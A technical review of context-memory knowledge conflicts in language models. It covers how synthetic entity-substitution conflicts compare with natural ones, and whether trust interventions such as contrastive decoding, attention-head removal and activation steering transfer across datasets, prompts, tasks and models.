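# Synthetic and naturally occurring knowledge conflicts as tests of whether trust interventions transfer

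## What it means for a trust intervention to transfer

A language model can answer a factual question from its parametric knowledge or from the context. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it answers from its weights when the prompt contains no supporting text. The context is the text that a user or a search system puts into the prompt. A knowledge conflict occurs when two sources of an answer disagree, and researchers have developed many methods for controlling which source the model follows. They tune most of these methods on conflicts they created themselves. A method transfers if it still works on conflicts, questions and models other than the ones its developers used.

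Argentina held the men's football world title from 2022 until 19 July 2026, when Spain won the final, as PBS News reported in *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). A model whose training data stop before that date will most likely answer Argentina if asked, with no context, which country is the reigning champion. Suppose a tester puts a report of the 2022 final before the question, with Argentina changed to Denmark throughout. A model that follows the report answers Denmark, which has never won the title. If the tester instead uses a real report, such as The Brussels Times' *Spain dethrone Argentina and win World Cup for the second time* (2026), a model that follows it correctly answers Spain.

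The doctored report and the newspaper report both contradict the model's memory, so both produce a context-memory conflict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) defined this as contextual knowledge contradicting what a model learned in training. The Denmark passage is a synthetic conflict, one that somebody made for a test. It uses entity substitution, which replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name, date or place. The newspaper report is a natural conflict, because the contradiction was already in existing text. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names updated information as a prevalent cause of context-memory conflicts. If a search system returns both the genuine 2022 report and the 2026 report, the two passages contradict each other, which is an inter-context conflict. From here on, "conflict" without a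 qualifier means a context-memory conflict.

Apart from their truth, the two reports differ in whether they mention the old answer. Substitution removes it from the passage, while the Brussels Times article repeatedly mentions Argentina, the memorised answer, as defending champions and as winners in 2022. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, found that models more often fail to update when their old, wrong answer also appears in the passage.

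A trust intervention is a change meant to alter which source a model follows. It may act on the prompt, the weights, decoding (the step that turns the model's output probabilities into words) or the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a text). Longpre and colleagues, for example, retrained models on passages with swapped answers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights fixed and adds a vector, called a steering direction, to the activations at one layer. Adding the vector makes the model answer from memory more often, and subtracting it makes the model favour the context.

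### Why developers want control in both directions

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the 2026 final to argue for trusting context, because facts change and a prompt is the easiest place to correct a model. They also give the opposing argument that anyone who can place text in a prompt can place a falsehood there. How much a model should rely on context can also change within one conversation. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, describe a user who gives a model an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then asks for criticisms of that argument. The model should stick closely to the article when summarizing it, but draw on what it learned elsewhere when criticizing it, because the article may state misleading claims as established fact.

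Not everyone accepts that control must work in both directions. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, hold that relevant context should always take priority over memory, because the world keeps changing. That rule is sensible when somebody has vetted the documents, but it gives the wrong result for the Denmark passage, which is relevant to the question but false. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls the question of when context should overwrite memory underexplored.

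Current models struggle both to ignore a passage and to rely on it, even when told explicitly which to do. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models with instructions to answer from their own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contradictory claim, and 71.8% when the contradictory claim was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its memory. Adding an explanation to the contradicting passage helped models on questions they should answer from the passage but hurt them on questions they should answer from memory. An evaluation with only the first kind of question would have counted the explanation as an improvement.

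Minder and colleagues use a score that exposes such one-sided gains. They ask each question twice with the same passage, once with an instruction to use the context and once with an instruction to ignore it. For $N$ question-passage pairs,

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if the model gives the passage's answer under the instruction to use the context, and $v_i$ is 1 if it gives the memorised answer under the instruction to ignore it; otherwise each is 0. A model that always repeats the passage scores zero. The same model has a perfect source-following rate for context, that is, the share of items on which it gives a named source's answer, whether or not that answer is true.

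### Five axes of transfer

A trust intervention transfers if it keeps its effect, without readjustment, when conditions change. The change can be in how the conflict was made, the subject area, the wording of the prompt, the task or the model. Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with the others.

Most existing tests cover only a narrow range of ways to create a conflict. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes most datasets as synthetic, made either by swapping entities or by having a language model write contradictions. Models can behave very differently on real text. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept the memorised answer on up to 20% of swapped passages after training on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and on up to 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. Kortukov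 and colleagues tested three open models on real passages that corrected the models' mistakes, and found that they kept the memorised answer in between 0.1% and 6.2% of cases. The comparison is loose, since the models were newer and the memorised answers were wrong instead of right, but it is a reason to doubt that an intervention strength tuned on swapped passages will suit real ones. Shaier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on one kind of artificial conflict did not easily generalise to conflicts made by other methods.

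Changing the subject area keeps the form of the question but changes the facts. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, used two subject areas, which they call tasks: the colours and the materials of things. Their paired prompts make the same false claim with high or low authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and an unverified rumour that it is. The models follow the claim more often in the high-authority version. Shih and colleagues estimated a direction in the activations that separates high from low authority, exchanged the values along it between paired prompts, and measured how much of the gap between the two rates this reproduced. On materials, a direction estimated from colours reproduced 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for a direction estimated from materials.

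Prompt wording can greatly affect how often a model answers from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital. Replacing the question-and-answer format with an unfinished sentence that opens "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points. (Their abstract gives a maximum of 80.) These models had no intervention applied, so the change is not itself a failure of transfer. But it means that an intervention of fixed strength starts from a different baseline under each wording, so anyone testing one has to measure the unmodified model again whenever the wording changes.

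The task is what the model has to do with the passage. Sun and colleagues varied the task while holding the facts constant. Conflict barely affected copying a sentence out of the passage, but it lowered scores on every task that needed knowledge. Lou and colleagues took a steering direction derived from short factual conflicts and applied it to answering from retrieved documents, recalling details of long conversations, and following formatting rules. They point out that context and memory need not compete in such tasks. A higher score on formatting rules may therefore come from closer attention to the prompt rather than from settling a conflict.

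Datasets tend to differ along several axes at once. A benchmark of retrieved documents usually differs from a swapped-name dataset in passage length, topic and question style, as well as in the origin of the conflict. If an intervention loses its effect on the benchmark, the drop alone is not enough to determine which of these differences caused it.

### Three senses of transfer between models

Claims that a method "works across models" cover three different experiments.

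A tester can reuse the same vector, or the same attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text), unchanged in another model. Minder and colleagues did this with a vector within one model family. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned to obey instructions about context, they found a single direction whose value decides which source the model follows. Setting that value by hand, with no instruction in the prompt, gave 83% pair accuracy, against 95% for written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary instruct model, which had never seen the fine-tuning data. In the base model, before any instruction training, it worked well with ten worked examples before the question but scored 0% without them. It was fairly ineffective in a fine-tuned copy of the base model. They suggest this may be because that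 copy's weights are furthest from those of the model where they found the direction.

This kind of reuse makes sense mainly between closely related models. Models with separate training histories don't share a coordinate system, so the entries of a Llama vector have no particular meaning in a Mistral model unless someone first learns a mapping. For unrelated models, the realistic test is to repeat the procedure with frozen settings, meaning that the tester chooses the layer, strength, threshold or set of components before seeing the test data and then keeps it fixed. Shih and colleagues chose their layers once, in Qwen2.5-7B, and used the layers at the same relative depth in the other models, re-estimating only the direction. Within the colour questions, the exchange closed 68% of the authority gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. The lower figure in OLMo may mean that the mechanism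 is weaker there, or that the layers chosen for Qwen are the wrong ones for OLMo. Choosing the layers again in OLMo would help to tell these explanations apart.

The remaining experiment is to retune from scratch by searching again for the layer, strength and direction on the new model. Minder and colleagues repeated their whole process on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B and found a comparable direction in each. Lou and colleagues likewise fit a direction and a strength for each of their four models. These results show that a workable direction exists in several model families, but they do not test transfer, because only the general idea is carried over from the old model. With enough freedom to search, a high score may reflect the search as much as the method. A developer who copies the published layer and strength into a new model has no reason to expect that score.

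A study can test transfer along one axis while retuning the intervention along another. Lou and colleagues tested transfer between datasets by fitting a direction and strength for Llama on NQ-Swap, a dataset of passages with swapped answers, and applying both unchanged to four other conflict datasets. They retuned the intervention for each model, so their comparison between models does not test transfer.

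Retuning does have a place in a transfer test, as the yardstick. Let $s_0$ be the unmodified model's score on the new data, $s_f$ the score with the frozen intervention and $s_r$ the score after refitting on those data. Then

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{s_f - s_0}{s_r - s_0}.$$

In the example of the colour and material directions, the borrowed direction closed 8.5% of the gap and the native one closed 57.4%. The baseline without intervention is 0%, so the borrowed direction retained about 15% of the native direction's gain. Both experiments exchanged activation values taken from prompts about materials, so only the direction was borrowed. Without the native direction's result, a reader could not tell whether 8.5% was poor or close to the most that any direction could achieve.

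### Copying a string and judging a source

All of this assumes that the score measures the right skill, which it often does only in part. One of Longpre and colleagues' examples asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven. Their edited passage replaces Saint Peter with the fashion designer Mary Quant, and the scoring counts "Mary Quant" as correct. They had a good reason for this, because they were concerned with models that ignore documents, and an absurd name makes it obvious whether an answer came from the passage. But a program with no knowledge would also pass if it returned the one personal name in the text. The test therefore rewards copying, whereas developers want a model that can judge which source to believe.

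The same ambiguity arises when a method is fitted. Lou and colleagues compute their direction from pairs of prompts, such as a question about the capital of France on its own and the same question after a sentence that names Lyon. The two prompts differ both in whether the sources disagree and in whether there is an answer to copy. As a control, the team computed directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory, which supply a string to copy but no conflict. These directions were weaker on all four datasets tried, so the conflict contributes something. On one of the four, ParaConflict, steering towards memory raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 86.5% with the conflict direction and to 72.6% with the control, so most of the increase on that dataset did not require conflict. Minder and colleagues report a related limit in their method, which works better when the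 passage states the answer outright. A model can repeat the 7 from a context that says (5+1)/2 = 7, but if the context says only that 5+1 = 8, it has to use the false premise in a further step, which the models do less well.

Models respond to more than the presence of a string. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B followed a false claim about colour 90% of the time when the wording was high-authority and 14% of the time when it was low-authority, although the string to copy was identical. This falls well short of judgement, because adding "definitely" to the claim that grass is purple provides no evidence for it.

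Using real text does not remove the problem by itself. In the tests by Kortukov and colleagues, every passage contains the true answer and every memorised answer is wrong, so always following the passage is correct. To distinguish copying from judging, a test needs both true updates and falsehoods. Suppose it has fifty of each, and an intervention makes a model follow the passage on ten more items in each group. The model gains ten correct answers on the updates and loses ten on the falsehoods, so its source-following rate rises by 20 points while its overall accuracy stays the same. To raise accuracy on both groups, an intervention would have to act differently on the Denmark passage and the Brussels Times report. Minder and colleagues leave to future work this kind of steering, in which the model itself determines when to use the context.

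## How trust interventions are fitted, and what each can overfit to

Developers fit every trust intervention to data, whether they are setting millions of weights, choosing a list of attention heads, or tuning a single number for its strength. An intervention overfits when these choices depend on a feature that goes with the right answer in the fitting data but not elsewhere. In swapped passages such as the Denmark report, the memorised answer is always missing, so a method developed on them could learn to follow the context only when that answer is absent. That rule would not lead a model to follow the Brussels Times report, which does mention the memorised answer, Argentina.

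### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can overfit to accidental patterns in the training data more than other interventions can. If every training passage contradicts the model's memory and the passage's answer always counts as correct, the model can get a perfect score by copying. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore adapt an earlier training recipe in *CUB*, a benchmark of methods for controlling context use. The recipe trains on relevant, irrelevant, empty and conflicting contexts, and the irrelevant and empty ones contain no answer to copy.

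A mixture of this kind helps only if the model can't tell the types apart by some shortcut. In the benchmark's version of CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, the irrelevant contexts are random facts unrelated to the question. A model trained on such contexts could separate them from conflicting ones by checking whether the passage mentions the question's subject. This shortcut is harder to use in the benchmark's Natural Questions data, where the irrelevant passage is a closely related paragraph from the same Wikipedia page as the correct one. Anyone reusing a fine-tuned model therefore needs to know the source of each type of passage as well as the proportions of the mixture.

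Choosing between prompt wordings is a form of fitting. Hagström and colleagues wrote six prompts for each dataset, had language models generate another six, and chose among them for each model. Their validation sets have 198 items, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The best of twelve equally good prompts can therefore score several points above the rest by chance.

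A prompt can also contain information that nobody would have in practice. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, wrote different instructions for different types of conflict. For paragraph-length falsehoods, the instruction opens with "The following passage contains misleading information". On a mixture of Denmark passages and Brussels Times reports, a tester could attach that sentence to the right items only after deciding which passages are false, which is the problem the intervention is meant to solve.

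The same wording can also have very different effects in different models. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) told GPT-2 XL to answer from its internal memory and ignore the context, and its use of memory on questions about capitals fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. GPT-2 XL was not trained to follow instructions, so the instruction may have worked as little more than extra text before the question.

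### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone and edits the output probabilities. For each word it generates, the model computes two sets of probabilities, one from the question alone and one from the question with the context. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of the next word $y$ without the context and $p_c(y)$ its probability with the context. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Context-aware decoding, or CAD, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses the next word from

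$$\pi(y) \propto p_c(y)\left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for words that the context makes more likely. The strength $\alpha$ sets how strongly the ratio affects the word probabilities, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding with the context in the prompt.

Suppose a model is asked which country won the men's World Cup in 2022 and is given a genuine report of the final, in which Argentina beat France. The context and the model's memory agree. With the question alone, the model gives Argentina an invented probability of 0.90 and France 0.02. With the report, it gives Argentina 0.80 and France 0.15, also invented, because the report repeatedly mentions France. At $\alpha = 1$, Argentina scores $0.80 \times (0.80/0.90) = 0.71$ and France scores $0.15 \times (0.15/0.02) = 1.13$.

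| Strength $\alpha$ | Score for Argentina | Score for France | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Argentina |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 | Argentina |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.13 | France |

These scores have not been rescaled to probabilities, so they can exceed 1. Above a strength of about 0.78, the model gives the wrong answer, even though its memory was right and the report confirmed it. This happens because the formula favors the word whose probability rose by the largest factor, and Argentina's probability was already so high that it could barely rise.

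Published studies use strengths above and below that point. Li and colleagues ran CAD at $\alpha = 1$, the value its developers chose for conflict data. In *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) set it to 0.5 after a search on validation data. The two papers' "CAD" scores therefore come from interventions of different strength.

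The composition of the validation data matters a great deal here. If every item contains a conflict and the context's answer always counts as correct, nothing in the score penalises a strength that would ruin the World Cup example. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, make this criticism of earlier decoding methods, which they say presume that every context conflicts with memory. Their own method, COIECD, adds a conflict detector. It sorts candidate words into those inside and those outside a band, and scores them differently. With $g(y) = \log p_c(y) - \log p_0(y)$,

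$$\text{score}(y) = \begin{cases} \log p_0(y) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{inside the band (no conflict)},\\ \log p_c(y) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{outside the band (conflict)}. \end{cases}$$

Yuan and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. At that value, the upper line simplifies to $\log p_c(y)$, which is ordinary decoding, and the lower line is CAD, so the detector switches CAD on or off for each candidate word.

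To build the band, they take the information content of each word, $-\log p_c(y)$, and subtract $H_0$, the entropy of the question-only distribution. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. The reasoning is that natural text keeps to a narrow range of entropy, so a word that departs from this range may signal a conflict. They then apply a softmax, which turns the differences into positive shares that add up to one:

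$$p_\delta(y) = \frac{e^{-\log p_c(y) - H_0}}{\sum_w e^{-\log p_c(w) - H_0}} = \frac{1/p_c(y)}{\sum_w 1/p_c(w)}.$$

$H_0$ is the same for every candidate word at a given step, so it cancels. Unless the released code departs from the published formula, the detector depends only on the probabilities with context, although its purpose is to notice how the context changed them. A setting called $\lambda$, 0.25 in their experiments, fixes the edges of the band. Working through the definitions, the likeliest word counts as conflicting only if at least one other word has more than $\lambda$ times its probability. (The other edge of the band catches words with almost no chance of being chosen.)

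In the World Cup example, France would need a probability above $0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.20$ but has only 0.15, so the detector leaves CAD off and the model correctly answers Argentina. If the report had changed the probabilities to 0.70 for Argentina and 0.25 for France, the detector would switch CAD on for both words and the model would answer France. The detector can also miss a real conflict. If a model reads the Denmark passage and still gives Argentina 0.85 and Denmark 0.10, Denmark is below the threshold and CAD stays off. A good value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on how sharply a model's probabilities peak, which can change with the model and the prompt format.

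Zhao and colleagues take a different approach, contrasting a relevant passage with a deliberately irrelevant one:

$$\pi(y) \propto p_0(y)\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities with the relevant and the irrelevant passage. In one version $\alpha$ is fixed at 1. In the other, the method sets $\alpha$ afresh for each word from the model's confidence, which is the probability of its likeliest word. If confidence is higher without context, $\alpha$ is 1 minus that confidence; otherwise $\alpha$ equals the confidence with the relevant passage. In the World Cup example confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.80, so $\alpha$ is only 0.10. This removes the search for a strength, but somebody still has to choose the irrelevant passage and the search system that finds the relevant one. Zhao and colleagues also base their later analyses on whichever version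 did better in their main results. Anyone applying the method to new data would have to make that choice before seeing the scores.

### Removing and scaling attention heads

Jin and colleagues' method, PH3, switches off selected attention heads. They begin with questions about capital cities that the model answers correctly from memory, and put a false sentence before each, such as "The capital of France is Rome." Then they score every head in three steps:

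1. They run the model on this prompt and record the output of every head.
2. They run it on a copy with a placeholder in place of the false capital, and record the outputs again.
3. They run the original prompt once more with every head held at its recorded output, except for one head, which gets its output from the altered copy.

If a head carries the false capital towards the answer, the last step weakens that answer. With $a_c$ for the context's answer and $a_m$ for the memorised one, the head's score is

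$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big)_{\text{original}} - \big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big)_{\text{one head altered}}\big].$$

A positive score means the head makes the model more likely to follow the context, and a negative score means it makes this less likely. To make the model follow the context, Jin and colleagues set the outputs of the lowest-scoring $k$% of heads to zero. To make it rely more on memory, they repeat the scoring with the country's name hidden instead of the capital's, and again remove the lowest-scoring heads.

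They choose $k$, the percentage of heads to remove, from 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 on a development set of 200 items. The choice varies with the task and is usually 5 for conflicts and 3 for answering from retrieved passages. Li and colleagues, who used PH3 as a baseline, describe the same six values as a number of heads. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so removing 5% means removing 51, and a baseline that removed only five would be a much milder intervention.

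JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", is Li and colleagues' own method. They select heads on several types of conflict at once, because they found that a head's role can reverse from one type to another. For each head, they measure how scaling its output up or down changes the probability of the desired answer. They discard any head that makes matters worse on any conflict type, then keep the best $K$. When the model answers a question, it first runs normally and the method saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In a second run, the method adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head:

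$$h_{\text{second}}' = h_{\text{second}} + \beta\, h_{\text{first}}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for one set of heads and negative for the other. The method uses two runs because changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then stop behaving as they did during selection. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem in Gemma-2B, using paragraph-length false passages. The probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 after removing the single best head, and 0.24 after removing the best three, but only 0.14 after removing the best ten.

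JuICE chooses its heads using only four items, which come from a dataset of capital cities for steering towards memory and from a dataset of proverbs with altered endings for steering towards context. $K$ is 5 in the smaller models and 10 in the larger ones. The positive factor is chosen from six candidate values and the negative factor from four, so 24 combinations are compared on validation data. Anyone claiming that the same heads work on a new dataset therefore also has to state which dataset's validation items were used to choose the factors. If the factors were chosen on the new dataset, only part of the intervention was kept fixed.

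Both methods can overfit to the repeated wording in their templates. In Li and colleagues' capital-city prompts, a false passage opens with "The capital city of France is Beijing", and the prompt ends with "The capital city of France is". A head can produce the false answer by matching the last few words to an earlier copy and repeating what came next. Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis models the use of context as this kind of copying. A newspaper report rarely contains the exact wording of a question followed by its answer, so heads chosen for this copying may not be the ones that matter when a model reads the Brussels Times.

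(Anyone tracing these methods through Lou and colleagues should know that their main results table swaps the two citations. Jin and colleagues developed PH3, and Li and colleagues developed JuICE.)

### Adding vectors to the activations

SpARE, from *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), edits a model's activations through existing sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), SpARE extracts the features that govern the choice between context and memory, then intervenes on them to favour one source. The SpARE paper reports that this choice is easiest to steer in the middle layers.

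The paper calls SpARE training-free, and it does leave the model's weights unchanged. But selecting the features that govern the choice of source still requires examples in which that choice is known. If those examples all come from swapped passages, the selection may include features that respond to a name that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as Mary Quant in a passage about the gates of heaven. The autoencoder's features also depend on the text it was trained on and the model whose activations it was trained to reconstruct.

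Lou and colleagues compute their steering direction more simply, from pairs of clean prompts (the question alone) and conflict prompts (the question after a contradicting passage). At one layer, they record the activations at the last token of each prompt, average them over all questions, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{clean}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{conflict}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

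Here $h$ is the activation at the last token of a new conflict prompt and $h'$ is its replacement. Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the average conflict activation in the fitting data exactly to the average clean activation, as if the passage had been removed. Larger values move it past the clean average, and negative values move it further away. On a new dataset, the difference between the two averages may have a different length or direction, so the same $\alpha$ may not have the same effect.

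Lou and colleagues choose the layer where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity, meaning that they differ most in direction. They exclude the final layer when its difference reflects an answer the model has already reached. This gives layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B. Because the rule doesn't use task scores, the layer can't overfit to them. However, the clean and conflict prompts also differ in length and in whether they contain a passage, and the cosine similarity reflects those differences too.

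The direction itself has the same weakness. A control direction computed from passages that agree with the model's memory had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the conflict direction $v$, and one computed from irrelevant passages had a similarity of about 0.88. Much of $v$ therefore seems to represent the presence of a passage, whatever it says, although $v$ steers more strongly than either control direction.

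Item selection narrows the data further. Lou and colleagues keep a question only if the model answers it correctly in its original form and in four paraphrases, and then gives the false answer after reading the passage. This guarantees that the model had learned the fact and processed the passage. It also excludes every case where the model kept its original answer after reading the passage, which are the cases that a user trying to strengthen reliance on context most needs to change. For NQ-Swap, they use 70% of the items to estimate the direction, 15% to choose $\alpha$ and 15% for testing.

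### Settings a report has to disclose

Readers can't tell whether an intervention was frozen or refitted unless the paper lists all its settings. Lou and colleagues write that they did not reselect any strength on their four other conflict datasets. Yet in their sensitivity analysis, the selected strength for steering Llama towards memory is 1.6 on two of those datasets, 2.8 on another and 3.0 on the fourth. If they had carried one strength over from NQ-Swap, it would be the same on all four. Without an explanation for the difference, the safer reading is that the direction stayed fixed but the strength may have changed.

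The score used to choose a method's settings matters as much as the settings themselves. Hagström and colleagues generally tune each method on each dataset's own validation set, for the best average over relevant, conflicting and irrelevant contexts. This compares the methods fairly, but only after each has been retuned for the dataset. The validation sets contain equal shares of the three types, so irrelevant contexts get a third of the weight in tuning, but they make up only 0.4% of the test set of DRUID, a collection of real claims and web evidence.

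The table lists what a report should state about an intervention before anyone can judge whether it transfers.

| Intervention | Fitting data to identify | Settings to state |
|---|---|---|
| All | Source dataset; how its conflicts arose; rule for keeping items; share of each context type; sizes of the fitting and validation sets | Prompt template and any worked examples; score used for tuning; number of combinations tried; every setting chosen again for a new dataset or model |
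| Fine-tuning | Origin of each type of passage and the target answer for it | Mixing proportions; which weights changed; learning rate; length of training; rule for choosing the final version |
| Prompting | Items used to compare wordings | Exact wording and position; number of candidates; whether the instruction reveals that the passage is false |
| Contrastive decoding | Validation items, including the share without a conflict | $\alpha$, or the rule that sets it; $\lambda$ for COIECD; source of any irrelevant passage |
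| Head removal (PH3) | Template and items used to score heads; development set | Layer and number of each removed head; $k$, and whether it is a percentage or a count |
| Head scaling (JuICE) | Head-selection items and their conflict types | Both sets of heads; $K$; both scaling factors and the dataset that determined them |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering (SpARE) | Examples used to select features; the autoencoder's own training data | Autoencoder; layers; selected features; strength in each direction |
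| Difference-in-means steering | Clean and conflict prompts | Layer and the rule that chose it; token position; $\alpha$ in each direction |

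## Building synthetic conflicts by replacing entities

Most synthetic conflicts follow a procedure that Longpre and colleagues published in 2021, or some variation on it. They start with an ordinary reading-comprehension item, which consists of a question, a passage and an answer that appears in the passage. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the questions whose answer is a named entity. Software labels each answer as a person, date, number, organisation or location, and discards questions with any other kind of answer.
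2. Confirm that the model answers correctly when it reads the original passage.
3. Choose a replacement for the answer.
4. Put the replacement everywhere the old answer stood in the passage, and count it as the new correct answer.
5. Ask the question again with the edited passage, and sort the reply into original answer, substitute answer or anything else.

In their example, the question is who the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage opens "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". The model answers Germany. Taiwan can replace Germany because both are locations, so in the edited passage the United States declares war on Taiwan on the same day. Answering Taiwan would now count as following the context, but the model repeats Germany, which counts as following its memory. An answer such as Japan would count as neither.

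Longpre and colleagues summarise the replies in a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitute answers. The ratio leaves out all other replies, which can hide what an intervention did. Suppose a model gives 15 original answers, 45 substitutes and 40 other replies on 100 items, so that $M_R$ is 15/60, or 25%. If an intervention turns 20 of the other replies into substitutes, $M_R$ falls to 15/80, or about 19%, although the model gives the memorised answer exactly as often as before. A tester should therefore report all three shares.

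Other replies were common in the original experiments, and some had been scored wrongly. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such replies to passages with same-type replacements. Eight were one of the two expected answers in a slightly different form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". In 19 cases the model had invented an answer that was not in the passage.

Step 2 is weaker evidence of memory than it looks, because a model that has just read "Germany" in the passage can answer "Germany" without remembering anything. One of their models had an $M_R$ of 29.5% on questions from its own training set and 1.5% on questions whose answers never appeared there. Part of that gap may be because the model had not memorized answers to the second group. Asking the question without a passage as well is a stricter check.

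### How the choice of replacement changes the test

Longpre and colleagues tried four rules for choosing the replacement entity. The table shows how each can change a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. Annotators judged 80 to 100 examples per row. They said whether the answer fitted the sentence grammatically and marked the words that answered the question. The researchers then compared those words with the intended answer.

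| Replacement rule | Saint Peter becomes | Grammatical | Annotator found the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

Replacing an answer with an alias, such as Simon Peter with Saint Peter, creates no conflict because both names refer to the same person. It therefore works as a control for the disturbance that any edit causes. Models still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the alias at least 15% of the time. Replacing an answer with one of a different type deliberately produces nonsense. When a name replaced a date or number in questions like those in the training data, the model kept its original answer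 in at least 83% of cases. A low source-following rate for context is reasonable on such items, and an intervention that raises it arguably makes the model worse.

They also found that a more popular substitute (measured by Wikipedia page views) made the model more likely to follow the passage on questions close to the training data. Two testers who draw replacements from different lists can therefore get different baselines from the same model and questions.

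A substitute may also be more convincing if it was once true, or is true under another reading of the question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compares random substitutes with valid alternative answers. The model favoured valid alternatives more than random substitutes on questions whose answers depend on time or place, but the type of substitute made little difference on ambiguous questions. In the World Cup example, a doctored report naming France, which won in 2018, might persuade a model more easily than one naming Denmark.

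### The datasets on which developers tune interventions

NQ-Swap applies same-type replacement to Natural Questions, whose passages come from Wikipedia. It has about 4,000 items, according to *AdaCAD* (2024). Each item includes the original passage and answer as well as the edited ones, so a tester can run a no-conflict control on the same question. Yuan and colleagues tested their decoding method on a dataset they call Counterfacts, which also applies Longpre and colleagues' method to Natural Questions. Counterfacts is easy to confuse with CounterFact, a different dataset with much shorter texts.

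A CounterFact prompt consists of a false sentence followed by the beginning of the same sentence. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) gives an example from the version that Ortu and colleagues adapted for studying conflicts. The context states that Geoffrey Hinton is employed by the BBC, and the model has to complete "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by", for which the memorised answer is Google. The paper also turns these prompts into a fact-checking task in which the false sentence is both the claim and the evidence for it. Another weakness is that the subject's name contains the answer in some CounterFact prompts.

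ParaConflict, a set of factual prompts that Li and colleagues built for JuICE, has a short and a long form of each conflict. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, on six subjects such as athletes' sports and company headquarters, with roughly 200 to 500 items per subject. The short form resembles CounterFact and consists of a sentence saying that LeBron James plays tennis, for example, followed by the same sentence without its last word. The long form, which they call coherent, continues with several sentences praising his achievements in tennis and ends with a question. GPT-4o wrote one template paragraph for each subject, and the researchers filled in the names.

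The long form is more effective at displacing the true answer. Averaged over the six subjects, Gemma-2B gave the true answer 78.1% of the time with no false text, 11.3% after the false sentence and 0.2% after the false paragraph. Coherence is only one possible reason, because the paragraph about LeBron James also repeats the word "tennis" four times and changes the prompt from an unfinished sentence into a question with an answer to complete. Li and colleagues saw attention heads reverse their roles between these two forms. Of the four heads whose removal most increased Gemma-2B's use of the short falsehoods, two decreased its use of the long ones when removed.

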